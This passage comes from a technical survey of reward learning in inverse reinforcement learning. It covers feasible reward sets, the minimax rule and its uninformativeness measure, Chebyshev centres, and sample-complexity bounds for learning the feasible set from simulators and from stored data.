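Each new piece of feedback either shrinks the feasible set or leaves it unchanged. *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning* (2026) combines demonstrations, comparisons, corrections and emergency stops by expressing them all as linear inequalities on the reward weights.

An application consists of a set $\mathcal X$ of possible choices and a loss $\mathcal L(r,x)\ge 0$, the error that choice $x$ would cause if $r$ were the target. The analyst has to define the loss for every reward, because any feasible reward might be the target. Some of the applications that Lazzati and Metelli list are:

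| Application | Choice $x$ | Loss if $r$ is the target |
|---|---|---|
| Imitating a policy $\bar\pi$ | a policy | $\lvert J^{\bar\pi}(r)-J^{x}(r)\rvert$ |
| Planning, perhaps under new dynamics | a policy | $J^*(r)-J^{x}(r)$ |
| Planning under a cost limit | a policy within the limit | best return within the limit, minus $J^x(r)$ |
| Judging how much better $\pi^1$ is than $\pi^2$ | a number | $\lvert x-(J^{\pi^1}(r)-J^{\pi^2}(r))\rvert$ |
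| Learning the reward itself | a reward | a distance such as $\lVert x-r\rVert_2$ |

The planning rows use returns from the environment where the agent will act, which may differ from the one where the expert acted.

### The minimax rule

Write $\mathcal F$ for the feasible set. The analyst cannot compute the true loss $\mathcal L(r^\star,x)$, but as long as $r^\star$ belongs to $\mathcal F$,

$$\mathcal L(r^\star,x)\ \le\ \max_{r\in\mathcal F}\mathcal L(r,x).$$

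The right-hand side depends only on the feedback and the application. The robust choice makes it as small as possible, and the value it reaches is the uninformativeness of the feedback for the application:

$$\mathcal I=\min_{x\in\mathcal X}\ \max_{r\in\mathcal F}\ \mathcal L(r,x).$$

Suppose the analyst can tolerate a loss of at most $\epsilon$. If $\mathcal I\le\epsilon$, the robust choice is safe to use. If $\mathcal I>\epsilon$, no algorithm can guarantee a loss of at most $\epsilon$ from this feedback, so the analyst has to collect more feedback or accept a weaker guarantee. More feedback cannot raise $\mathcal I$, because it can only shrink the set over which the maximum is taken.

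The uninformativeness belongs to the feedback and the application jointly. In the three-action task with an optimal expert, the same demonstrations give very different values:

| Application | Robust choice | Uninformativeness |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing among all three actions | the first action | 0 |
| Choosing after a rule forbids the first action | second and third equally often | 0.5 |
| Estimating $r_1-r_2$ | 0.5 | 0.5 |
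| Estimating $r_2-r_3$ | 0 | 1 |

When the answer is a single number, the robust choice is the midpoint of the range of feasible answers, and the uninformativeness is half the length of that range. The last two rows follow because the two differences range from 0 to 1 and from $-1$ to 1.

Researchers sometimes measure ambiguity by the size of the feasible set instead. *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning* reports the fraction of a disk of reward weights that satisfies all the constraints. This measure is useful for comparing kinds of feedback when no application is in mind, but it can be a poor guide to harm. The feasible set in the table fills a third of the cube but is harmless for planning in the original task. In the two-door building, the entropy-regularised expert's frequencies impose an exact equation on the reward, so the feasible set has zero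 volume, but the analyst may still lose half a point after the rewiring.

### From pass or fail to degrees

The pass-or-fail test of Skalse and colleagues, which requires all feasible rewards to lead to the same output, is the closest predecessor of this framework. Skalse and colleagues treat a data source as a function $f$ that turns a reward into data, such as a policy or a ranking of paths. An application is a function $g$ that turns a reward into an output. Each function sorts the rewards into groups on which its value is constant. The data suffice for the application if

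$$f(r)=f(r')\ \Longrightarrow\ g(r)=g(r')\qquad\text{for all rewards } r,r',$$

which means that every group of $f$ lies inside a single group of $g$.

This test does not depend on a loss function or a particular data set, so one proof holds for every target reward. It can also be used to compare data sources. For instance, if neither of two sources makes the other redundant, combining them leaves strictly less ambiguity than either alone.

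They find that a person who makes mistakes in comparing paths can reveal more about the reward than one who never does. If mistakes become rarer as the gap in return widens, exactly as the standard logistic model assumes, then their frequency reveals the size of the gap, while error-free comparisons reveal only which path has the higher return.

Knowing the order of the returns is not always enough for planning. Suppose three paths have returns of 0, $m$ and 1, where $m$ is between 0 and 1. A safe action always leads to the middle path, while a risky one leads to the best or the worst path with equal probability. The safe action is better if $m$ exceeds 0.5, but this cannot be determined from the order, so the application fails the test. Under the minimax rule, the analyst can choose each action half the time and lose at most 0.25 on average.

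Lazzati and Metelli require only that some choice $x$ has a loss of at most a threshold under every feasible reward. A threshold of zero is a little more lenient than the older test, although they write that it recovers that test. The older test requires every feasible reward to have the same set of optimal policies. The three-action task fails it, because the constant reward makes every policy optimal and $(1,0,0)$ makes only the first action optimal. But playing the first action is optimal under every feasible reward, so the uninformativeness is zero.

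The quantitative framework requires more of the analyst, who must supply a loss and then solve a minimax problem. The older test can be hard to carry out, and the minimax problem can also be hard to solve, especially for planning.

### Two rewards that nearly agree

To illustrate the difference, Lazzati and Metelli take a task with one state and three actions and a feasible set of just two rewards:

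$$r^{(1)}=(1,0,0),\qquad r^{(2)}=(1-\Delta,\,1,\,0),\qquad 0<\Delta\le 1.$$

The first action is optimal under $r^{(1)}$ and the second under $r^{(2)}$. Planning, the application here, therefore fails the pass-or-fail test for every positive $\Delta$, even though the first action is only $\Delta$ worse than the second under $r^{(2)}$.

The third action is never useful. Let a policy play the first action with probability $q$ and the second with probability $1-q$. Its regret is $1-q$ under $r^{(1)}$ and $q\Delta$ under $r^{(2)}$. Raising $q$ lowers one and raises the other, so the larger of the two is smallest where they are equal:

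$$1-q=q\Delta\quad\Longrightarrow\quad q=\frac{1}{1+\Delta},\qquad \mathcal I=\frac{\Delta}{1+\Delta}.$$

For $\Delta=0.1$ the candidates compare as follows:

| Policy | Regret under $r^{(1)}$ | Regret under $r^{(2)}$ | Worst regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| First action always | 0 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| First action with probability 0.909 | 0.091 | 0.091 | 0.091 |
| Even mix of the first two | 0.5 | 0.05 | 0.5 |
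| Second action always | 1 | 0 | 1 |

Lazzati and Metelli say the robust approach would favour an even mix of the first two actions, but this is true only when $\Delta=1$. For any $\Delta$ below 0.5, the even mix has a larger worst-case regret than the first action alone, and at $\Delta=0.1$ it is five times as large. They also equate the uninformativeness with $\Delta$, but $\Delta$ is the smallest worst-case regret only among policies that don't randomise. Neither error affects the framework.

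The gain from randomising is small here, and it holds only on average, since regret is averaged over the policy's random choices. If $r^{(1)}$ is the target, the robust policy loses a full point about one time in eleven and nothing otherwise. Someone who acts only once and could not bear to lose a whole point would do better to play the first action, which never loses more than 0.1.

### When the choice is itself a reward

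An analyst may want a reward as the output because the reward itself is the object of study, the application is still unknown, or existing software plans from a given reward. In these cases $\mathcal X$ is the set of all rewards under consideration, and the loss $\mathcal L(r,x)$ measures how far the learned reward $x$ is from the target $r$.

The minimax rule then selects the Chebyshev centre of the feasible set, which is the point whose greatest distance to any feasible reward is smallest. That distance, the Chebyshev radius, is the uninformativeness. If the analyst instead picks an arbitrary feasible reward, the loss can be as large as the set's diameter, the greatest distance between two feasible rewards.

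The centre need not belong to the set. *On the Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Lazzati and Metelli, 2025), an earlier version of the same paper, gives the example of a driver who is late and drives at 100 km/h on a road with a limit of 50. Under one possible reward the driver always drives fast, and under another only when late. For a day with no hurry, the first reward predicts 100 km/h and the second predicts 50. A prediction of 75 is off by 25 km/h in either case, and any other prediction could be off by more. The robust reward is therefore one that predicts 75 km/h, although the analyst is certain that it is not the driver's reward.

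One might blame this on the gap between two isolated rewards, but it can also happen in a convex set. Suppose a task has three actions with rewards between $-1$ and 1, and all the analyst knows is that the rewards average at least $\tfrac13$. The feasible set is a solid with corners at $(1,1,1)$, $(-1,1,1)$, $(1,-1,1)$ and $(1,1,-1)$, which Lazzati and Metelli use as an example. Let the loss be the max norm, the largest error in any of the three rewards. Each reward can be as low as $-1$ or as high as 1, so the worst error of an estimate $x$ is

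$$\max_{r\in\mathcal F}\lVert x-r\rVert_\infty=1+\max_i\lvert x_i\rvert .$$

Only $(0,0,0)$ brings the worst-case error down to 1. Its rewards average zero, which contradicts the only thing the analyst knows. Any feasible estimate has at least one reward of $\tfrac13$ or more, so its worst-case error is at least $\tfrac43$. Requiring a feasible estimate would therefore raise the worst-case error by a third.

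Under Euclidean distance, the centre of a closed convex set always lies in the set. Moving any outside point to the nearest point of the set would bring it closer to every feasible reward.

A third kind of example comes from planning. Let the loss of a learned reward be the largest regret among the policies that are optimal under it, since the analyst can't control how a planner breaks ties. Lazzati and Metelli consider two feasible rewards for three actions, $(1,0,0.5)$ and $(0,1,0.5)$. Using one when the other is the target gives a loss of 1. A reward such as $(0,0,1)$ makes the planner choose the third action, which gives a loss of 0.5 whichever of the two is the target. No feasible reward makes the third action the unique best, even if every mixture of the two rewards is added to the set.

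Using a reward as an intermediate step can also increase the worst-case loss. When a rule forbids the first action in the original three-action task, the robust policy plays the other two equally often and loses at most 0.5. No reward can make an ordinary planner do this reliably. If the learned reward gives one of these actions a higher value, the planner always plays it. The planner may also play one action all the time when their values are equal, so the worst loss is 1 in both cases. If the software can accept a policy, the analyst should choose the policy directly.

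### How much the centre gains over an arbitrary reward

Suppose the loss is a metric, which means that it is symmetric and satisfies the triangle inequality. Let $a$ and $b$ be two feasible rewards at the greatest distance $D$, and let $c$ be the centre. Then

$$D=\mathcal L(a,b)\ \le\ \mathcal L(a,c)+\mathcal L(c,b)\ \le\ 2\,\mathcal I ,$$

so the radius is at least half the diameter. Choosing the centre cannot reduce the worst error by more than 50% compared with the worst feasible pick. For estimates of a single number, the reduction is exactly 50%. The same goes for the max norm, because the midpoint of each coordinate's range is at most $D/2$ away from any feasible value.

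For Euclidean distance, Heinrich Jung's theorem of 1901 gives a bound in the other direction. In $n$ dimensions,

$$\mathcal I\ \le\ \sqrt{\frac{n}{2(n+1)}}\;D .$$

In the plane, an equilateral triangle attains the bound, with its centre 0.577 side lengths from each corner. With three reward values the factor is 0.612, and it approaches 0.707 as the number of states, actions and steps grows. The centre therefore reduces the worst Euclidean error by 29% to 50%, whatever the shape of the feasible set.

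The planning loss is not a metric, so the robust choice can reduce the worst-case error to zero. In the three-action task with an optimal expert, learning $(1,0,0)$ when the target is constant causes no loss, but learning the constant reward when the target is $(1,0,0)$ can cause a loss of 1. The feasible set thus has a radius of 0 and a diameter of 1. Lazzati and Metelli prove that in a task with $H$ steps and rewards between 0 and 1, the radius can be 0 while the diameter is $H$, the largest loss possible.

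These ratios compare the robust reward with the worst choice from the feasible set, and actual methods may do better than that. Ng and Russell's margin rule also selects $(1,0,0)$ in the three-action task for a small enough penalty, so it has zero planning loss there. In the max-norm example, the worst-case error is 2 for an arbitrary feasible reward, $\tfrac43$ for the best feasible reward and 1 for the centre, so most of the improvement is available without leaving the feasible set.

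### What the case for minimax assumes

Lazzati and Metelli justify the minimax rule on the grounds that there is no probability distribution over rewards. The analyst knows only that the target lies in the feasible set, so they can't compute an average error. If a trustworthy prior exists, the rule ignores it. Suppose surveys show that 95% of drivers who speed when late keep to the limit otherwise. A prediction of 50 km/h is then off by 2.5 km/h on average, while the robust prediction of 75 km/h is always off by 25 km/h.

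Filling the gap with a uniform prior is also a substantive assumption. Lazzati and Metelli (2025), in *Generalizing Behavior via Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Closed-Form Reward Centroids*, prove that a uniform prior over a cube of rewards can make some policies more likely to be optimal than others. For example, a very patient agent might be able to stay where it is and collect one reward forever, or move somewhere with a choice of two repeatable rewards. If all the rewards are independent and uniform, moving is optimal with probability two-thirds before anyone has seen a demonstration. One could defend that as a fair reflection of the value of having options, but it means the prior is not neutral between staying and moving.

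The minimax rule also has an implicit prior. In the two-reward example with $\Delta=0.1$, this prior assigns a probability of 9% to $r^{(1)}$ and 91% to $r^{(2)}$. The first two actions then have the same expected reward, and the robust policy is one of the optimal policies. The rule singles out this prior because it makes the unavoidable expected regret largest, and the prior may be quite implausible. The rule also needs bounds on the rewards, because scaling up a feasible reward scales up the regret, and the choice of bounds can affect the result.

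The guarantee also requires the target to be in the feasible set, which Lazzati and Metelli explicitly assume. This assumption is strong for human demonstrators, because their behaviour may not fit the model used to infer their preferences. *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) describes the true relationship between people's preferences and behaviour as much more complex than any of the standard behaviour models. If the driver would go at 120 km/h on a free day, a prediction of 75 km/h is off by 45, which exceeds the bound of 25.

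Finally, the analyst has to know the loss in advance. Lazzati and Metelli think the analyst almost always does. When the loss isn't known, they suggest using one that covers a whole family of applications, such as the largest error in the return of any path. This avoids solving a separate problem for each of the exponentially many paths.

However, a robust reward can be a poor choice for a particular application, such as planning. In the three-action task with an optimal expert, the paths are the three actions, so this loss is the max norm. Each action's reward can be anything from 0 to 1, and the unique robust reward is $(0.5,0.5,0.5)$. It estimates every action's reward to within 0.5, which is the best possible guarantee. But because it is constant, a planner using it might play the worst action and lose a full point. The reward $(1,0,0)$ has no planning loss, but its worst estimation error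 is 1. An analyst who needs both estimation and planning therefore needs two rewards, even though there is only one target.

### The charge of overcaution

In *Generalizing Behavior*, Lazzati and Metelli themselves call worst-case methods potentially "overly conservative" and prefer to average over the feasible rewards. In the driver example, a prediction of 50 or 100 km/h might be exactly right, while the robust prediction has a smaller maximum error but is certain to be 25 km/h off. If the feasible set also contains a reward under which the driver would go at 150 km/h, the robust prediction rises to 100, however far-fetched that reward is, because the method doesn't weight rewards by how plausible they are.

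Part of the reply is that minimising the worst regret is a more moderate standard than maximising the worst return. If the feasible set contains a reward that is zero everywhere, every policy has a worst return of zero or less. If all the rewards are also non-negative, every policy has a worst return of exactly zero, so maximising the worst return gives no basis for choosing between them. Regret under the zero reward is zero for every policy, so that reward has no effect on the robust choice, which depends only on rewards under which the analyst could have done better.

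Including the far-fetched reward in the driver's feasible set doubles the worst-case error from 25 to 50 km/h, so the analyst can see the effect of allowing for it. The analyst can respond by watching the driver on one ordinary day, or by ruling out speeds above some limit and stating that as an assumption. If a prior gave the same reward a tiny weight instead, the prediction would look precise even if the weight had no basis.

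These replies are convincing when a large error is much worse than several small ones, or when the analyst can still collect feedback. They are weaker for a decision that recurs thousands of times with modest stakes, because the average loss matters there and even a rough prior may do better than none.

### Robust in other senses

"Robust" has several other meanings in reward learning, one of which concerns uncertainty about the dynamics. Suppose that, unlike in the original example, the analyst knows the reward is a point for being in room X but does not know whether anyone has changed where the doors lead. As Lazzati and Metelli note, Viano and colleagues (2021) address this kind of problem by choosing a policy against the worst transition model in a set around an estimate. *Preference-Based Reward Learning under Partial Observability with Inexact Dynamics* (2026) analyses a related source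 of error, in which an inaccurate dynamics model distorts the features of each path used in maximum-likelihood learning from comparisons. A better model of the dynamics would reduce that error, but the analyst would still not know whether the expert cared about the door or the room.

The minimax rule takes every constraint as true, so it has no protection against wrong labels. If someone records a comparison the wrong way round, the resulting half-space may exclude the target. Methods for noisy preferences, such as that of Cheng and colleagues (2024), are designed to limit the influence of faulty labels on the learned reward.

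In *Causally Robust Reward Learning from Reason-Augmented Preference Feedback*, Hwang et al. (2026) use "robust" to mean resistant to spurious features. They ask for the reason behind each preference, so that the reward model can link the preference to that reason rather than to a feature that merely accompanies it. Their method reaches up to 1.5 times the baselines' reward accuracy under distribution shift. In the framework of constraints, a stated reason is extra feedback. A visitor who explains "I opened door A to get to room X" removes the ambiguity that made a coin toss the best available policy.

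The method closest to the minimax rule is the pessimistic method of Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2023), which optimises a policy against the worst reward in a confidence set around an estimate. The two optimisations have almost the same form, but the confidence set represents estimation error and shrinks as comparisons accumulate, whereas the feasible set can stay wide even with unlimited data.

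## How much data it takes to learn the feasible set

The minimax rule assumes the feasible set is known, but the set depends on the expert's policy and the dynamics, which an analyst usually has to estimate from samples. If the estimated set omits feasible rewards, the computed worst-case loss may be too low. If it includes infeasible ones, the robust choice guards against rewards that the data could have ruled out.

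### When two sets of rewards are close

Metelli and colleagues measure the error of an estimated set $\hat{\mathcal F}$ by its Hausdorff distance from the true set $\mathcal F$. For each reward in one set, find the nearest reward in the other, and note the largest of these distances. Do the same with the sets swapped, and keep the larger result:

$$\mathcal H(\mathcal F,\hat{\mathcal F})=\max\Big\{\max_{r\in\mathcal F}\min_{\hat r\in\hat{\mathcal F}}\lVert r-\hat r\rVert_\infty,\ \max_{\hat r\in\hat{\mathcal F}}\min_{r\in\mathcal F}\lVert r-\hat r\rVert_\infty\Big\}.$$

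An algorithm learns the set to accuracy $\epsilon$ with confidence $1-\delta$ if, for every task and expert, this distance is at most $\epsilon$ with probability at least $1-\delta$. Its sample complexity is the number of samples it needs to do this.

Suppose the expert in the three-action task plays the first action 99% of the time and the second 1% of the time. If the expert is optimal, both actions must be best, so the true set requires $r_1=r_2\ge r_3$. An analyst who has seen only the first action will estimate the set as $r_1\ge r_2$ and $r_1\ge r_3$. This estimate contains $(1,0,0)$. The nearest reward in the true set is $(0.5,0.5,0)$, and the distance between the two sets is 0.5.

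A small Hausdorff distance is enough for the minimax rule to work. Moving every reward by at most $\epsilon$ changes any policy's return by at most $H\epsilon$, and therefore changes its regret by at most $2H\epsilon$. Every feasible reward has a neighbour within $\epsilon$ in the estimated set, and the reverse also holds, so each policy's worst regret is the same over the two sets to within $2H\epsilon$. The policy that is robust for the estimated set then satisfies

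$$\max_{r\in\mathcal F}\text{regret}\ \le\ \mathcal I+4H\epsilon ,$$

where $\mathcal I$ is the uninformativeness for the true set. One $2H\epsilon$ comes from evaluating the chosen policy on the wrong set, and the other from evaluating its best rival there.

### The set as a linear program

Estimating the feasible set is easier with a compact description of it. Defining the set by comparison with rival policies takes one inequality per policy, and a task with 10 states, 4 actions and 5 steps has about $10^{30}$ deterministic policies. Linear programming duality reduces the number of inequalities to 201.

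Let $V$ be any function of state and step that is zero after the last step and satisfies the Bellman inequalities

$$V_h(s)\ \ge\ r_h(s,a)+\mathbb{E}[V_{h+1}(s')]\qquad\text{for all } h,s,a .$$

Take any policy $\pi$, multiply each inequality by $d^\pi_h(s,a)$ and add them all up. As in the log-loss proof, the later values cancel, which leaves

$$V_1(s_1)-\langle d^\pi,r\rangle=\sum_{h,s,a}d^\pi_h(s,a)\big(V_h(s)-r_h(s,a)-\mathbb{E}[V_{h+1}(s')]\big)\ \ge\ 0 .$$

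So $V_1(s_1)$ is at least every policy's return. The optimal value function satisfies the same inequalities, and its value at the start is $J^*(r)$. Minimising $V_1(s_1)$ over all such $V$ therefore gives the same value as maximising $\langle d,r\rangle$ over all occupancy measures. These two problems are a linear program and its dual.

An expert's shortfall is then at most $t$ if and only if some $V$ satisfies the Bellman inequalities and

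$$V_1(s_1)-\langle d^{\pi^E},r\rangle\ \le\ t .$$

The left-hand side is the duality gap at the expert's occupancy measure. For an optimal expert, $t=0$ and the gap must be zero. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator* (Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues, 2026) gives the version for discounted tasks, in which each additional demonstrator adds one such constraint.

In the three-action task, $V$ is a single number that must be at least each reward and at most $t$ above $r_1$. Such a $V$ exists exactly when $r_1\ge r_2-t$ and $r_1\ge r_3-t$, as before.

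When the gap is zero, every term of the sum above must be zero for $\pi=\pi^E$, so the Bellman inequalities are equalities wherever the expert goes. This recovers the formula with value functions and non-negative gaps, except that all actions may have positive gaps in states the expert never reaches. The stricter definition forbids this because it requires optimal behaviour in every state.

The constraints are linear in the unknowns $r$ and $V$, so standard software can test whether a reward is feasible or optimise a linear quantity over the feasible set. For example, an analyst can compare two policies by solving one linear program for the smallest feasible difference in return and another for the largest, then taking the midpoint as the robust estimate.

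### The price with a simulator

The most generous sampling assumption is access to a generative model, a simulator that the analyst can put in any state at any step. The analyst tries an action and observes a next state and the action that the expert would take. Metelli and colleagues analyse US-IRL, a simple algorithm for this setting. It samples every combination of state, action and step equally often, and stops once its confidence bounds are narrower than $\epsilon$. It then computes the feasible set as if the estimated dynamics were the true ones.

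If the analyst already knows the expert's policy, the number of samples it needs grows as

$$\frac{H^3SA}{\epsilon^2}\Big(\log\frac1\delta+S\Big),$$

up to logarithmic factors, where $S$ and $A$ are the numbers of states and actions. They also prove a lower bound of the same order, so no algorithm can scale better on the hardest tasks.

If the dynamics can change from step to step, the analyst must learn $HSA$ next-state distributions. An error in one affects the reward in proportion to the value of later states, which can be as large as $H$, so each distribution takes about $H^2/\epsilon^2$ samples to learn. If the dynamics are the same at every step, the analyst can pool samples across steps, which reduces the number needed by a factor of $H$.

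The $S$ in the brackets appears because the analyst is learning a whole set of rewards. The Hausdorff distance covers even the reward for which the estimated dynamics are most misleading, so the analyst has to learn the entire next-state distribution. For a single reward, the analyst needs only the average of one value function over the next states, and the number of samples this takes does not depend on the number of next states. With 100 states and 95% confidence, $S$ is 100 and $\log(1/\delta)$ is only about 3.

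The first analysis of the problem avoided this factor. Metelli, Ramponi, Concetti and Restelli showed in 2021 that about $\gamma^2SA/((1-\gamma)^4\epsilon^2)$ samples are enough in discounted tasks. But their error measure fixes one reference reward in each set and requires only that the other set contain a reward close to it. Metelli and colleagues point out that this problem is easier because it has no maximum over the reference rewards. In *A Lower Bound for the Sample Complexity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Komanduru and Honorio (2021) proved a lower bound of order $S\log S$ trajectories for identifying one reward from a finite list in tasks with two actions.

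The 2023 upper and lower bounds scale the same way, but their constants differ greatly. For 10 states, 4 actions, 12 steps, $\epsilon=0.1$ and 97% confidence, the lower bound is about 25,000 samples and the upper bound is several billion. The formulas are useful for predicting how the number of samples needed changes when a task doubles in size, but not for deciding how large a data set to collect.

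Learning the expert's policy takes comparatively little data under the optimal model. An optimal expert plays only the best actions, so the feasible set depends on which actions the expert plays, not how often. An action that the expert plays 1% of the time has about a 95% chance of appearing at least once in 300 visits to the state. The number of visits needed doesn't depend on $\epsilon$, but it grows without limit as the rarest action gets rarer, so Metelli and colleagues have to assume a minimum frequency for the actions the expert plays. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Sub-optimal Experts* shows that adding suboptimal experts makes estimation more demanding, but uniform sampling is still the best possible, up to constant and logarithmic factors, if those experts are close enough to optimal.

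### Restrictions that make the set jump

These bounds rely on a continuity property. If the estimated dynamics are close to the true ones and the analyst has correctly identified the expert's actions, the estimated feasible set is close to the true one. The property can fail when the analyst restricts the rewards further.

In one of Metelli and colleagues' examples, the expert's action leads to a good state with probability slightly above one half and to a bad state otherwise. The other action leads to each with probability exactly one half. If rewards depend only on the state, the expert's choice implies that the good state is worth at least as much as the bad one. But a tiny error can put the estimate of the first probability below one half, and then the same choice implies the opposite. With rewards between $-1$ and 1, the true set contains the reward that gives 1 to the good state and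 $-1$ to the bad one. The nearest reward in the estimated set gives 0 to both, so the distance between the two rewards is 1 no matter how small the estimation error is.

If rewards may also depend on the action, a tiny bonus for the expert's action makes up for the error, and the sets stay close. Requiring the same reward function at every step, or a minimum margin between the expert's action and the others, can also cause a jump. With the margin requirement, the estimated set can even be empty.

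This complicates the use of state-only rewards to reduce ambiguity. The restriction may shrink the feasible set greatly, but near a tie the result depends on which side of the tie the estimate happens to fall. In the published version of their paper, Metelli and colleagues add that this limitation comes from estimating the set through the dynamics and does not make state-only rewards unlearnable in general.

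### States that are hard to reach

Without a simulator, an analyst can reach a state only by acting in the environment. If some states are nearly unreachable, no reasonable amount of data will give an accurate reward everywhere. Zhao, Wang and Bai (2023), in *Is Inverse Reinforcement Learning Harder than Standard Reinforcement Learning?*, therefore measure the error only at the states a given policy visits. To compare two rewards, they take the absolute difference between the policy's values under each, average it over the states the policy visits at each step, and use the largest of these averages.

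To extend this to sets, they use the formula that generates a feasible reward from a value function $V$ and gaps $G$. Applying it to the same pair $(V,G)$ under the true and the estimated dynamics gives two rewards, and the error is the largest distance between them over all pairs. The Hausdorff distance instead matches each reward with the nearest reward in the other set, so it is never larger than this error if both compare individual rewards in the same way. However, the new measure is weaker than Metelli and colleagues' requirement in that it ignores errors in states the policy never visits.

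Zhao and colleagues' algorithm for stored data, RLP, subtracts a penalty from each estimated reward, and the penalty is larger where there are fewer observations. With high probability, the estimate $\hat r$ is then nowhere above its true counterpart $r$. If $\pi$ is optimal under $r$, $\hat\pi$ is optimal under $\hat r$, and the two rewards differ by at most $\epsilon$ in the return of $\pi$, then

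$$J^{\hat\pi}(r)\ \ge\ J^{\hat\pi}(\hat r)\ \ge\ J^{\pi}(\hat r)\ \ge\ J^{\pi}(r)-\epsilon .$$

Without the penalty, the first step could fail, because a planner might favour an action whose value looks high only by chance.

RLP needs about $H^4S^2C/\epsilon^2$ episodes in the worst case. The coefficient $C$ compares how often the policy of interest visits each state-action pair with how often that pair appears in the data, and it is infinite if the policy visits a pair that the data don't contain. When the data are full expert trajectories and the policy of interest is the expert's own, $C$ is 1 and one factor of $H$ disappears.

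If the analyst can explore the environment, a second algorithm, RLE, looks for a policy that covers it well and then runs RLP on the data from that policy. The number of actions replaces $C$, and the guarantee holds for all policies at once. However, the theorem requires $\epsilon\le H^{-9}(SA)^{-6}$. For 10 steps, 10 states and 4 actions, that is about $2\times10^{-19}$, so the result is asymptotic and doesn't cover any accuracy that an analyst would ask for.

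Zhao and colleagues also show a weakness in the measure behind AceIRL, an earlier exploration algorithm by Lindner, Krause and Ramponi (2022). They construct pairs of problems that are at distance zero under the AceIRL measure, although the feasible rewards are at distance 1 under Zhao and colleagues' measure.

### What stored data leave open

The coefficient $C$ obscures a case in which no amount of data is enough. If nobody ever tries an action in some state, the data contain no information about where it leads, so two environments that differ only there produce identical data but may have different feasible sets. Lazzati, Mutti and Metelli (2024) conclude in *Offline Inverse RL* that the feasible set is not learnable from such data, and they replace it with two sets that are. The sub-feasible set contains the rewards that are feasible under every environment compatible with the data, and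 the super-feasible set contains those that are feasible under at least one. The true feasible set lies between these two, and Lazzati et al. prove that no learnable sets enclose it more tightly.

Suppose the expert in the building with two doors always opens door A and reaches room X, and nobody in the data opens door B. Let $a$ and $b$ be the rewards for opening doors A and B, and $x$ and $y$ the rewards for being in rooms X and Y. Door B leads to room Y, but the data are also consistent with it leading to room X, or to each room some of the time.

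| Set | Condition on the reward |
|---|---|
| Sub-feasible | $a+x\ge b+\max(x,y)$ |
| Feasible | $a+x\ge b+y$ |
| Super-feasible | $a+x\ge b+\min(x,y)$ |

The first condition implies $a\ge b$. More generally, Lazzati and colleagues prove that when the data come only from a deterministic expert, every reward in the sub-feasible set gives the expert's action at least as high an immediate reward as any alternative in every state the expert visits. Such data can therefore never establish the feasibility of a reward under which the expert gives up immediate reward for a later benefit. Lazzati and colleagues call this undesirable because it brings the method close to plain copying of the expert's actions. The restriction disappears wherever data from a more exploratory policy show that the alternative action leads somewhere different.

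The super-feasible set matters more for a robust choice because only it is sure to contain the target. Suppose the reward depends only on the rooms, and an agent will later be able to choose between them directly. If the analyst knows that door B leads to room Y, the demonstrations show that $x\ge y$, and choosing room X has no regret. If door B might lead to room X, the super-feasible condition becomes $x\ge\min(x,y)$, which is always true. The expert may have wanted room Y but been unable to reach it, so the worst-case regret rises from 0 to 0.5. More demonstrations by the same expert would not lower it, but trying door B would reveal where it leads.

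Lazzati and colleagues give two algorithms for stored data. IRLO estimates the dynamics and computes the subset and superset from that estimate. With finite data, its superset may exclude the target. PIRLO instead considers all dynamics within a confidence region, which makes the subset smaller and the superset larger. With probability at least $1-\delta$, the true set lies between PIRLO's two sets, even when the data are scarce. The worst-case loss over PIRLO's superset is then an upper bound on the loss under the target. Neither IRLO nor a Hausdorff guarantee provides this bound by itself. The extra data PIRLO needs grows as $H^6$ and is inversely proportional to $\rho$, the smallest probability with which the data-collecting policy visits a state-action pair that the expert uses.

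A third approach applies linear programming directly to the expert's trajectories. Kim, Zhang and colleagues, in *A Unified Linear Programming Framework for Offline Reward Learning*, replace the occupancy measure and the dynamics with empirical frequencies. They relax the equality constraints because sampling error could make even the expert's own behaviour violate them. Under a coverage assumption, the expert's shortfall is at most of order $\sqrt{SA/N}$ for every reward in the estimated set, where $N$ is the number of trajectories. The estimated set is convex, unlike the sets that result from Zhao and colleagues' penalties, so it is easier to optimise over.

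This guarantee limits how wrong the included rewards can be. For the minimax rule, the analyst also needs to know that the target is included. The program sets the reward to zero for any state-action pair that does not occur in the data, so it would assume, without evidence, that opening door B has zero reward.

### The bounds side by side

The table gives the leading terms and leaves out constants and most logarithms. The accuracy $\epsilon$ measures a different error in almost every row, so a smaller entry does not necessarily mean a better algorithm. Samples are individual simulator queries for the first two algorithms and whole episodes for the last four. $Z$ is the number of combinations of state, action and step that the data can reach, which is at most $HSA$.

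| Algorithm | Access | Error covers | Upper bound | Lower bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform sampling, 2021 analysis | simulator | a reference pair of rewards | $\dfrac{\gamma^2SA}{(1-\gamma)^4\epsilon^2}$ | not given |
| US-IRL | simulator | every reward, everywhere | $\dfrac{H^3SA}{\epsilon^2}\big(S+\log\frac1\delta\big)$ | same order |
| RLE | exploration | every reward, all policies | $\dfrac{H^4S^2A}{\epsilon^2}$ | $\dfrac{H^3SA\min(S,A)}{\epsilon^2}$ |
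| RLP | stored data | every reward, one policy | $\dfrac{H^4S^2C}{\epsilon^2}$ | $\dfrac{H^2SC\min(S,A)}{\epsilon^2}$ |
| IRLO | stored data | subset and superset | $\dfrac{H^3Z}{\epsilon^2}\big(S+\log\frac1\delta\big)\log\frac1\delta$ | open |
| PIRLO | stored data | as IRLO, with sure inclusion | IRLO's, plus $\dfrac{H^6}{\rho\,\epsilon^2}\big(S+\log\frac1\delta\big)\log\frac1\delta$ | open |

Only US-IRL has matching upper and lower bounds in every variable. The bounds for RLP and RLE differ by one or two factors of $H$, and by more when there are more states than actions. The 2026 theorems of Kim and colleagues take the demonstrators' occupancy measures as known and bound the ambiguity that remains, so they don't close these gaps.

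### Scoring rewards when there are too many states

Every upper bound in the table grows with the number of states, which rules these algorithms out when the states are camera images or board-game positions. *How does Inverse RL Scale to Large State Spaces?* proves that assuming a linear Markov decision process, where rewards and transition probabilities are linear in a modest number of known features, is not enough to learn the feasible set efficiently. Under the same assumption, the amount of data ordinary reinforcement learning needs can depend on the features alone.

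The paper's answer is to change the learning target. Instead of asking whether a reward belongs to the set, it assigns each reward a score, its incompatibility with the expert:

$$\overline{\mathcal C}(r)=J^*(r)-J^{\pi^E}(r).$$

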